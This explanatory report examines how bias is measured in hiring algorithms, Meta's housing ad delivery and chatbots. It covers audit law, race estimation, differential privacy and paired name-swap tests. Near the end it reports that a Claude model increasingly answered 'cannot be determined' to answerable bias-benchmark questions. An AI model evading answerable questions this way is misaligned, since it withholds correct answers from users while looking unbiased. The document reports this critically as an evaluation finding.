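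The company also aimed to correct each model for bias before releasing it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. This is compatible with the later findings, because the 2026 data cover 555 models and a model that selects evenly among the people used to test it may not do so among later applicants, but no one has shown that this is what went wrong.

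Bana had expected the company to be an example of good practice and told Smith that buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value. She guesses that the cause is behaviour in the games acting as a proxy for race. For instance, someone living in poverty may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The choice of training examples could add to the problem, because if the 50 employees are mostly white, the model may select for a style of play more common among white people. The researchers had no data on who those employees were and present no causal evidence.

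Bana also points out that the earlier research covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas and perhaps outside US law. The objection about overseas positions also applies to the new study, where only about a third of the applicants who gave a country lived in the United States and the most common city was London. The 10.62% is therefore not the share of US jobs that would fail under US guidelines.

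Harver, which bought pymetrics in August 2022, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. The data end four months after the purchase, so they can't show how Harver's current models treat applicants.

### Rejection by every employer

pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. Someone who applied to two of its clients within that time usually had no second chance to play, and 42 of the models served more than one employer. If a model disadvantages a group, the same disadvantage can therefore follow its members from one company to the next, where no single employer's audit would reveal it.

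Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models, but they would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed ten.

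For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there looked independent, which they take as a sign that relying on one vendor causes the repeated rejections. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in strength, and even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Repeated rejection is also bias only if it falls more heavily on some groups.

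### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use some automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The audits report impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

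Many employers may not have enough data of their own, so the city allows audits that use a vendor's historical data from several employers. The city's worked example appears to merge all the data across positions and employers. An employer could publish a reassuring ratio of 0.90 even if the model for its own vacancy has a ratio of 0.6. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately.

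An employer can avoid publishing anything by deciding that the law does not cover its software. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 study that calls this "null compliance". If a company posts no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that the city has no way to verify what companies do disclose. An employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that it is exempt, so published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

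In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring tools, between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The city has promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

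### Federal policy in late 2026

Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, allows workers to bring claims over disparate impact, whether or not it was intended. The worker must first show that a specific practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

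In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out a much narrower reading of disparate-impact liability. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional and treats disparate impact only as a way of uncovering probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which faced possible liability if it kept a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, but also discriminated by throwing out the results because of race. By the same reasoning, a vendor that adjusts its models to even out selection rates might itself be accused of discrimination.

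According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders argue that the Supreme Court has long treated both kinds of discrimination claim as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls existing civil rights law one of the few tools for holding automated hiring systems to account.

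The opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, but it affects what federal agencies pursue. The EEOC has shifted its enforcement away from disparate impact, and it projected in its agenda that it would rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan had gone to the White House for review.

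The agency may also end up with less data. In July it voted to stop requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their workforce each year, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The proposal still needed final approval when Greene described it. Those reports cover employees, so they couldn't have revealed the disparities among pymetrics applicants. But employers that stop recording race altogether could no longer check their models job by job.

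### What a gap in selection rates doesn't show

Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the scores predict job performance, and comparing selection rates can't show whether they do. Suppose that in the invented finance job, 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants would do the work well. A model that picked exactly those people would have an impact ratio of 0.75. A model that picked 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants at random would have the same ratio, even though it would be useless as a predictor.

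Equal selection rates don't prove that a model is good either, since an employer that tossed a coin for each applicant would pass the four-fifths rule given enough applicants. The Uniform Guidelines ask employers to validate a procedure that has an adverse impact, for example by showing with data that people who score higher perform better at important parts of the job. A pymetrics model's ability to recognise the client's current staff is weak evidence that its scores predict job performance, because those employees may share ways of playing the games that have nothing to do with their work.

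The gap also doesn't prove that the employer meant to discriminate, or that a fairer model would have worked equally well. The researchers didn't know whom the employers eventually hired. Recruiters might have widened or narrowed the gap, although they had little chance to help applicants whose applications they never read.

Bana advises employers to advance a random sample of applicants regardless of the model's recommendation, see how they do, and repeat this as the work changes. The sample would include people the model rejected, whose results are otherwise missing, just as a bank has no repayment records for people it refuses to lend to. If Black applicants the model rejected did as well at interview as white applicants it recommended, the employer would have good reason to distrust the model. Job performance would be better evidence, since interviewers can be biased too, but to get it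 the employer would have to hire some of the applicants its model rejected.

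## Meta's housing advertisements: checking groups when race is not recorded

Most organisations that run AI systems don't know their users' race. Some have never asked, and others aren't allowed to. US lenders, for example, generally can't ask applicants for their race outside mortgage lending. Even when an organisation does ask, many people leave the question blank, as about 60% of pymetrics applicants did. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department in 2022, it had to check whether its housing advertisements were reaching people of different races, but it had no record of anybody's race. It therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, and used the estimates to monitor each advertisement while it ran.

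### How delivery can become uneven

An advertiser tells Meta whom it wants to reach. Whenever one of those people scrolls to a space for an advertisement, the advertisements that could fill it compete in an automatic auction. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the advertisement with the highest total value wins, and Meta calculates that value from the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the advertisement. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If women have clicked on similar advertisements more often than men, the model may predict a higher rate for women, and Meta may then show a new advertisement mostly to women even though the advertiser asked to reach everybody.

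Meta had already stopped housing advertisers from choosing an audience by age or gender, and it was removing inputs that use protected attributes from the models that deliver these advertisements. Delivery can still be uneven after both steps, because the models learn from what people click.

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that it had broken the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act at the time, and agreed to develop what became the Variance Reduction System.

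### Comparing two audiences

The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement (the eligible audience) with the people to whom Meta showed it (the actual audience). The eligible audience includes only recent users who match the advertiser's criteria. Meta gives more weight to users who have received more advertisements in the past 30 days, so a heavy Facebook user counts for more than somebody who visits once a week. Each time Meta shows the advertisement to somebody is an "impression".

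The measure of the gap is called variance, although it has nothing to do with variance in statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Suppose the eligible audience is 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while the impressions are 70% white, 8% Black, 13% Hispanic and 9% other. The differences are 10, 7, 2 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 20. The variance is half of that sum, or 10%, which is the share of impressions Meta would have to move to other groups to match the eligible audience.

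In this example, the variance of 10% was within the looser of the settlement's two limits, but Black users received only about half the impressions that would match their share of the eligible audience. Dividing each group's share of impressions by its share of the eligible audience gives 1.17 for white users and 0.53 for Black users, an impact ratio of 0.46. An employer with that ratio would be far below the four-fifths threshold. The variance measure is especially lenient about disparities that affect small groups. If Black users make up 5% of the eligible audience, an advertisement that none of them ever sees can have a variance of only 5%.

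The variance also depends on the baseline, which is the eligible audience. If an advertiser targets a mostly white area, the eligible audience is mostly white, so the variance can be zero even if hardly any Black people see the advertisement.

Meta also measured sex and race separately. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that this leaves people unprotected against discrimination based on a combination of the two. For example, Black women, Black men, white women and white men could each make up a quarter of the eligible audience but receive 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the impressions, respectively. Half the impressions would go to women and half to Black users, so both variances would be zero, although Black women would get less than half of their share.

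### Checking an advertisement while it runs

An advertisement has no audience to test before its release. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta instead checks the audience repeatedly while the advertisement runs. After a set number of impressions, the system updates its counts for each group and recalculates the variance. A model then raises or lowers the advertisement's bid for particular users, and the next batch of impressions shows whether the gap has narrowed. The model receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and information on which groups are getting too few impressions, but not the user's race.

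Meta first tried the system in a simulation built from its own logs, where the number of housing advertisements with a variance above 10% fell by 92% for sex and 68% for race. In a two-week trial on the live system, the number fell by only 76% for sex and 54% for race. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the simulator, which did not reproduce the auctions perfectly.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

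For sex, Meta used what people had entered in their profiles. For race, it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from the research organisation RAND. BISG starts with the racial make-up of everybody in the US census who has a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

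P(area | race) is the share of people of a given race who live in the person's area. Suppose 60% of people with the person's surname are Black and 40% are white, and the person's area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents.

- Black: 0.60 × 0.0002 = 0.00012
- White: 0.40 × 0.0001 = 0.00004

The total is 0.00016, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.00012 ÷ 0.00016, or 75%. The area raises the estimate from 60% because a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live there.

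The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. This is often wrong, partly because relatives tend to live near each other. A Black family with a surname held mostly by white people may also have moved to a mostly white suburb for reasons that also affect which advertisements they see.

If one race had a probability above 50%, Meta labeled the person as that race, so the person in the example would be labeled Black. A higher cut-off makes the labels more accurate but leaves more people unlabeled.

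### How wrong estimates change the gap

BISG's errors depend on where people live, which may also affect the advertisements they see. The errors therefore may not simply shrink the measured gap between groups, as random errors would by putting some people from each group in the other.

In this invented example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users live in two areas. Area A has 800 of the Black users and 200 of the white users, and area B has the reverse. Surnames don't help predict race here, so each user's estimated chance of being Black is 80% in area A and 20% in area B. A 50% cut-off therefore classifies everyone in area A as Black and everyone in area B as white. The table shows the share of each group that sees an advertisement.

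| Who sees the advertisement | True rates | Rates using labels | Rates using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of Black users and 50% of white users in both areas | Black 30%, white 50% | Black 34%, white 46% | Black 36%, white 44% |
| 20% of everybody in area A and 50% of everybody in area B | Black 26%, white 44% | Black 20%, white 50% | Black 26%, white 44% |
| In area A, 40% of Black and 90% of white users; in area B, 10% of Black and 45% of white users | Black 34%, white 54% | Black 50%, white 38% | Black 48%, white 40% |

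In the first row, delivery depends only on race, and labelling reduces the apparent gap from 20 points to 12. In the second row, delivery depends only on area, and labelling increases the apparent gap from 18 points to 30. In the third row, white users are more likely to see the advertisement in both areas, but the labels make Black users appear more likely to see it, because more people see it in area A than in area B.

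The last column counts each person in area A as 80% Black and 20% white instead of giving them a label. This gives exactly the right answer in the second row, where people in the same area have the same chance of seeing the advertisement whatever their race. It does worse than labelling in the first row and still gets the direction wrong in the third.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) tested both approaches on mortgage applications from people whose race was known, using location as the proxy. Labels generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while probabilities tended to understate it. These results do not necessarily hold for other data. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite later research on advertising in which ignoring errors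 in estimated race could make disparities look smaller.

An analyst can't tell from the estimates alone which row of the table applies, and needs at least a sample of people whose race is known.

### Noise to protect individuals

Even totals can reveal something about a person. If an advertisement's count of Black viewers rises by one just after a certain user sees it, somebody with access to the counts can learn how Meta classified that user. Meta therefore added random noise to them. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one entry in the data. In the version that Timmaraju and colleagues give as an example, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation

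σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

Here Δ is the most one entry can change the count, which is 1 for an impression. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is about 10 impressions, and halving ε doubles it.

Meta added noise separately to each batch of impressions. If a batch contains 20 impressions for Black users, noise of about 10 makes the count almost useless. After 100 batches, the count is 2,000 but the noise is only about 100, or 5% of the count, because positive and negative errors partly cancel out. The noise therefore matters most for advertisements with few impressions and for small groups. Imana and colleagues report that Meta disclosed neither its ε nor its batch size.

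### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement set a minimum for "coverage", the share of housing advertisements whose variance was no more than 10% or 5%, and raised the minimum in three steps during 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

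| Variance | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and also met slightly higher targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. But in the summer of 2024, about one in six housing advertisements had a racial variance above 10%.

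Guidehouse's own calculation of coverage matched Meta's to the last decimal place, but Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirmed only the later steps. To check the earlier ones, Guidehouse invented about 10,000 people with surnames and areas drawn from the census, and both companies estimated their race. Guidehouse counted 6,807 white people, and Meta counted about 6,828 on average with the noise included, so Meta had evidently implemented BISG correctly. The test couldn't measure how often BISG is wrong, because the invented people had no real race to compare with the estimates.

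In the same test, adding the noise to identical data raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. Over 30 runs, the variance for one invented advertisement ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average the noise made Meta look worse, because a random change to two similar audiences usually makes them less alike. Guidehouse later identified two situations in which noise could make Meta's results look better, such as when many advertisements lie just above a limit, but concluded that neither affected its verdict.

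The cut-off for assigning a race had an even larger effect. When Guidehouse raised it from 50% to 60%, without noise in either case, coverage at the 10% limit fell from 96% to under 60%. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% cut-off because it was common practice. That reason is fair for deciding whether Meta had complied, but it doesn't show how evenly the advertisements reached people of different races.

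### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help, using only tools available to any advertiser. They bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They declared one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched the system on, and left the other undeclared.

The researchers did not need BISG because North Carolina's public voter records include race. For the tests on race, they uploaded lists with Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another. Meta tells advertisers in which region people saw an advertisement, so the researchers could infer the viewer's race from the region.

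Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These figures probably make the system look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's calculation of the eligible audience's make-up and estimated it from advertisements the system had already adjusted. But the change in delivery is clear without that estimate. Black users' share of impressions for the hair product fell from 60–65% without the system to 43–44% with it.

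Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without publishing targets for them. When the researchers declared the hair product advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, the Black share was 55–60%, not much lower than without the system. This was one advertisement shown to three audiences, so it is only slight evidence that the voluntary version was weaker.

The test also exposed weaknesses in the settlement's metric. Variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equally delivered to both sexes. In the 36 pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8%, a drop that would not have appeared in any compliance report.

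Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political advertisements that exempting the largest 19% would leave 79% of all impressions unchecked. They don't claim that Meta did this, but the targets would have allowed it.

### After June 2026

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending the court's oversight, the coverage targets and Meta's duty to submit its results to a reviewer. The Justice Department's case page lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024, but the department last updated the page in January 2025.

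In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta promised to keep improving the technology. The page was last updated in December 2023 and, as of July 2026, didn't mention that the settlement had ended. Meta may well be running the system as before, but the settlement no longer requires it to prove this. Outsiders could repeat the paired test, which cost $20 per advertisement in the original study.

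### Other ways to find out who belongs to a group

The most direct alternative is to ask people their race. Their answers are usually more accurate than a guess from a surname. But if the users a company serves worst also trust it least and skip the question, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one.

A company can also have a trusted third party do the matching. The company sends a list of users and outcomes, and the third party adds each user's race from its own records and returns only the totals for each group. The company does not receive individual users' race, but the third party still needs a source for that information. Guidehouse did not play this role, since it never received data about individual users.

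In 2024, LinkedIn published a method that starts with BISG estimates and improves them with a survey in which a small sample of members gave their own race. Two parties then carry out the calculation on encrypted data, so that neither sees the other's records, and they add noise to the totals. Unlike Meta's arrangement, this method allows the estimates to be checked against people's own answers. The check depends on the quality of the sample, though, and few members answered.

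### The privacy objection

People who never told Meta their race may object to Meta estimating it. They can't refuse, they may not know about it, and the estimate may be wrong. A database of estimated races would also be dangerous if it leaked, or if somebody later used it to decide who sees which ads.

However, avoiding estimates of people's race doesn't protect them from unequal treatment. The hospital risk score disadvantaged Black patients without using race, and researchers could show this only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. According to Guidehouse, Meta kept no lasting record of anyone's estimated race and used the estimates only in totals. This addresses much of the worry about leaks and misuse, but not the complaint that nobody asked for consent.

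Imana and colleagues question whether the noise was worth the loss of accuracy. BISG is public, so anybody who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate, and Meta did not explain clearly what threat the noise was meant to prevent. A company can also use the noise as an excuse when an outsider's figures disagree with its own. But the noise still protects information about which advertisements a person saw, which BISG can't reveal. It reduces accuracy very little for large advertisements, so the case for it there is good. For small ones, an auditor needs at least to know how much noise there is.

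### What European law allows

European data protection law treats racial and ethnic origin as sensitive and generally forbids organisations from processing it without a specific justification. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides one for high-risk systems. Their providers may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access, record why they needed the data and delete the data after correcting the bias. They may not pass it to anyone else, which makes it harder to use a trusted third party.

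The Act's list of high-risk uses includes targeted job advertisements but not housing advertisements, so the original permission would not have covered Meta's system. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI rather than supply it.

However, a company with permission to process data on race still has to obtain it. BISG depends on census tables of race by surname and by area. France's census doesn't ask about race, so a company there would have to ask its users.

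## ChatGPT: changing the user's name and comparing the answers

Meta had to estimate its users' race before it could compare groups, but testers who can send requests to an AI system don't need to know anyone's race or sex, because they choose the name that goes with each request. OpenAI tested ChatGPT this way, running real users' requests under different first names and comparing the answers. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the newer models showed a harmful gender stereotype in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers, although the rate was higher for some tasks, especially writing stories.

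### Why free text needs a different test

Comparing selection rates in hiring starts with counting yes and no decisions. A chatbot's answer to "help me write a cover letter" can't be counted that way, and there is no single right answer to check it against. Comparing the answers that women and men actually receive wouldn't help much either. If women's answers used simpler words, that might be because women had asked different questions.

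In a paired test the request is the same for both groups, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the name. The system treats the two groups alike if, for every possible answer,

P(answer | request, name from group A) = P(answer | request, name from group B)

The test has to compare probabilities because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The same question asked twice may get two different answers, so a difference between one pair of answers doesn't show that the name caused it.

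Social scientists used the method on people long before ChatGPT. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented job applications to employers. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily got callbacks at a 50% higher rate than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha.

That experiment measured how employers treat the people they judge, which Eloundou and colleagues call third-person fairness. Their study is about first-person fairness, or fairness towards the user. They argue that people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

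### How names and requests entered the test

ChatGPT could learn a user's name in several ways. The user might paste in a résumé or write a profile under "Custom Instructions". If the user mentioned their name in a chat, the "Memory" feature could store it for later chats. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of users' chats.

The researchers inserted names through both Memory and Custom Instructions. In GPT-4o mini, then OpenAI's most widely used model, stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came through Memory, possibly because OpenAI's standard text for Custom Instructions described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Mostly the same tasks had the highest rates with either method, so a tester who used only Custom Instructions would have identified most of those tasks but underestimated how common the stereotypes were.

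The requests came from ChatGPT Plus subscribers in late 2023 and early January 2024, with personal details removed. A language model sorted about 11.4 million of them by task, and 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as debugging code or giving career advice. The researchers kept up to 20,000 requests per task, about 1.1 million in total. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

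The researchers used 30 names to compare women and men and another 320 for comparisons involving race. For each request, they drew two names at random from each group, which gave four pairs of answers. When they compared races, they kept sex the same, so they compared Black women's names, for example, with white women's names.

### Subtracting chance differences

One request in the study asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that ChatGPT picks education half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25% it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

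net rate = share of pairs that show a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that show it in reverse

Here the net rate is zero. If ChatGPT instead picks education for 80% of women and 50% of men, the stereotype appears in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs and its reverse in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so the net rate is 30%. In a simple case like this, the net rate equals the gap between the two selection rates, 80% and 50%.

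Averaging over many requests can still hide bias, because a stereotype on one request and the opposite treatment on another would cancel out, as pymetrics' gaps did when pooled across jobs. Eloundou and colleagues say they rarely found requests on which the opposite treatment was more common than the stereotype.

### A language model as grader

OpenAI had GPT-4o compare the answers because the chats were private and there were millions of pairs, too many for a team to read. GPT-4o was given the request and both answers, and chose one of three verdicts: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would be. It graded each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because a model may favour whichever answer comes first.

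The grader wasn't told which answer had gone to which user. In an earlier version it was told, and it labelled almost any difference as harmful. When the researchers swapped the labels on the same two answers, it often called the swapped version harmful too, which was inconsistent.

To check GPT-4o's grading, the researchers recruited people online to judge small samples of answers to publicly available requests. The gender sample had 50 pairs. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4o's scores rose exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

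| What they judged | Correlation with people's average rating | How often both leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes about women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

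The last column exaggerates the disagreement, since many scores were close to zero and could easily have come out positive or negative. Even so, GPT-4o was a good substitute for people on gender but a poor one on Hispanic stereotypes, so a low measured rate for Hispanic users is weak evidence that ChatGPT treated them fairly.

The researchers also tried graders from other companies and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but on Hispanic stereotypes Meta's largest Llama model had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, twice GPT-4o's, while two of Anthropic's three Claude models were at about zero. A tester should therefore check a grader separately for each group. Eloundou and colleagues suggest showing the grader some rated examples first, or training it on human ratings.

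### What OpenAI found

On a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the newer models. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models. The other five stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to somebody with an Asian-sounding name.

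GPT-4o also rated the answers on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity, and the ratings did not differ significantly by sex or race. A broader search found small differences. Answers to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is statistically significant because the sample was large, but GPT-4o's judgments of simplicity often differed from people's, so readers might not notice any difference.

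A low rate could also mean that the test is insensitive. The researchers could check this by testing versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Bias in these versions was roughly 3 to 12 times as high as in the finished models. For the question "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave an answer about a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was Melissa, and about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was Anthony. The finished model gave the answer 11 for both names.

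Rates this low are invisible in a small test. If f is the share of pairs that show the stereotype and r is the share that show its reverse, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is about

n = 7.84 × (f + r) ÷ (f − r)²

About 470 pairs are enough when f = 2.2% and r = 0.2%, but about 9,400 are needed when f = 0.11% and r = 0.01%. A company that tried 500 pairs and found nothing could rule out a problem as common as the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo's storytelling, but not one that affects one request in 1,000.

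All six models are now several generations old, so these rates don't describe today's ChatGPT. They also cover only English requests, two sexes and four racial groups. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private chats, but the researchers published the text that gives the model a user's profile, so anyone can run a similar test with their own requests.

### Bias tests in system cards

Developers now usually release a new model with a "system card", a document that describes how they tested it. Recent cards from Anthropic have a bias section with three parts: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). None of these tests whether the user's own name changes the answer.

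BBQ is a set of questions about people from different groups. One question is which of two men, one Asian and one Black, uses drugs. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell. In another version, the Asian man was caught with heroin and the Black man is a drug counsellor, so the right answer is the Asian man.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a bias score close to zero on BBQ. But across recent versions of Claude, accuracy on the questions that gave enough information to answer fell from 88% to 81% and then 72%. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it nearly always said the answer could not be determined. A model that said this every time would have no measurable bias but would be useless. Eloundou and colleagues make the same point about a chatbot that never responds.

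Anthropic's test of political even-handedness also compares answers to paired requests, but the requests differ in the political side they take rather than in who makes them. The version Anthropic published in November 2025 used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to AINews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and two other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, largely agreed with its grades. Their agreement is useful, but it can't reveal a blind spot all three models share.

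OpenAI has also tested GPT-5 for political bias with 500 prompts and reported 30% less bias than in earlier models, according to AINews' *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*. Political pressure may partly explain this focus on political bias. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic made its announcement while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

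### Care notes with the person's sex swapped

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used a paired test on summarising case notes, a task that social workers increasingly leave to AI. The notes described the needs of 617 older people in one London local authority. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite each note with the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith", an 87-year-old woman, became "Mr Smith", with the same flat and reduced mobility. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length.

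Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Two were from 2019, and the other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024. Each model wrote 3,702 summaries about women and 3,702 about men. The table shows how many words on each of four themes appeared in the newer models' summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
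| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health for men than for women (an average of 4.1 per summary versus 3.9) and 8% more on mental health. The significance test treats every word as separate evidence, but six summaries of one note probably repeat each other, so the results are less certain than they look.

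Gemma's summaries used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often describing a man as having a "complex" medical history where the matching woman had just a medical history. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Rickman also checked whether the models were inventing illnesses for men and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so the gap came from leaving out women's problems.

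A score for positive or negative tone would have been easy to misread here. Both scoring tools that Rickman used rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but a summary of a frail person can sound more positive because it leaves out their problems. Rickman had rejected a third tool because it gave different scores to the original notes and their sex-swapped copies, before any model had summarised them. Anyone who uses software to grade bias can run the same check.

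Councils allocate care according to need, so Rickman warns that women could receive less care. The study didn't test this, because no social workers used the summaries to make decisions. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people choosing between job candidates copied the bias in a simulated AI's recommendations, though a recommendation influences people much more strongly than the wording of a summary.

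Llama 3's clean result also needs some caution, because Llama 3 had tidied and rewritten the notes it later summarised, and it may have treated text in its own style more consistently. Rickman had to leave out notes about domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the person's sex would have changed the situation. A paired test can't cover cases where sex matters to the facts, and bias may do the most harm in those cases.

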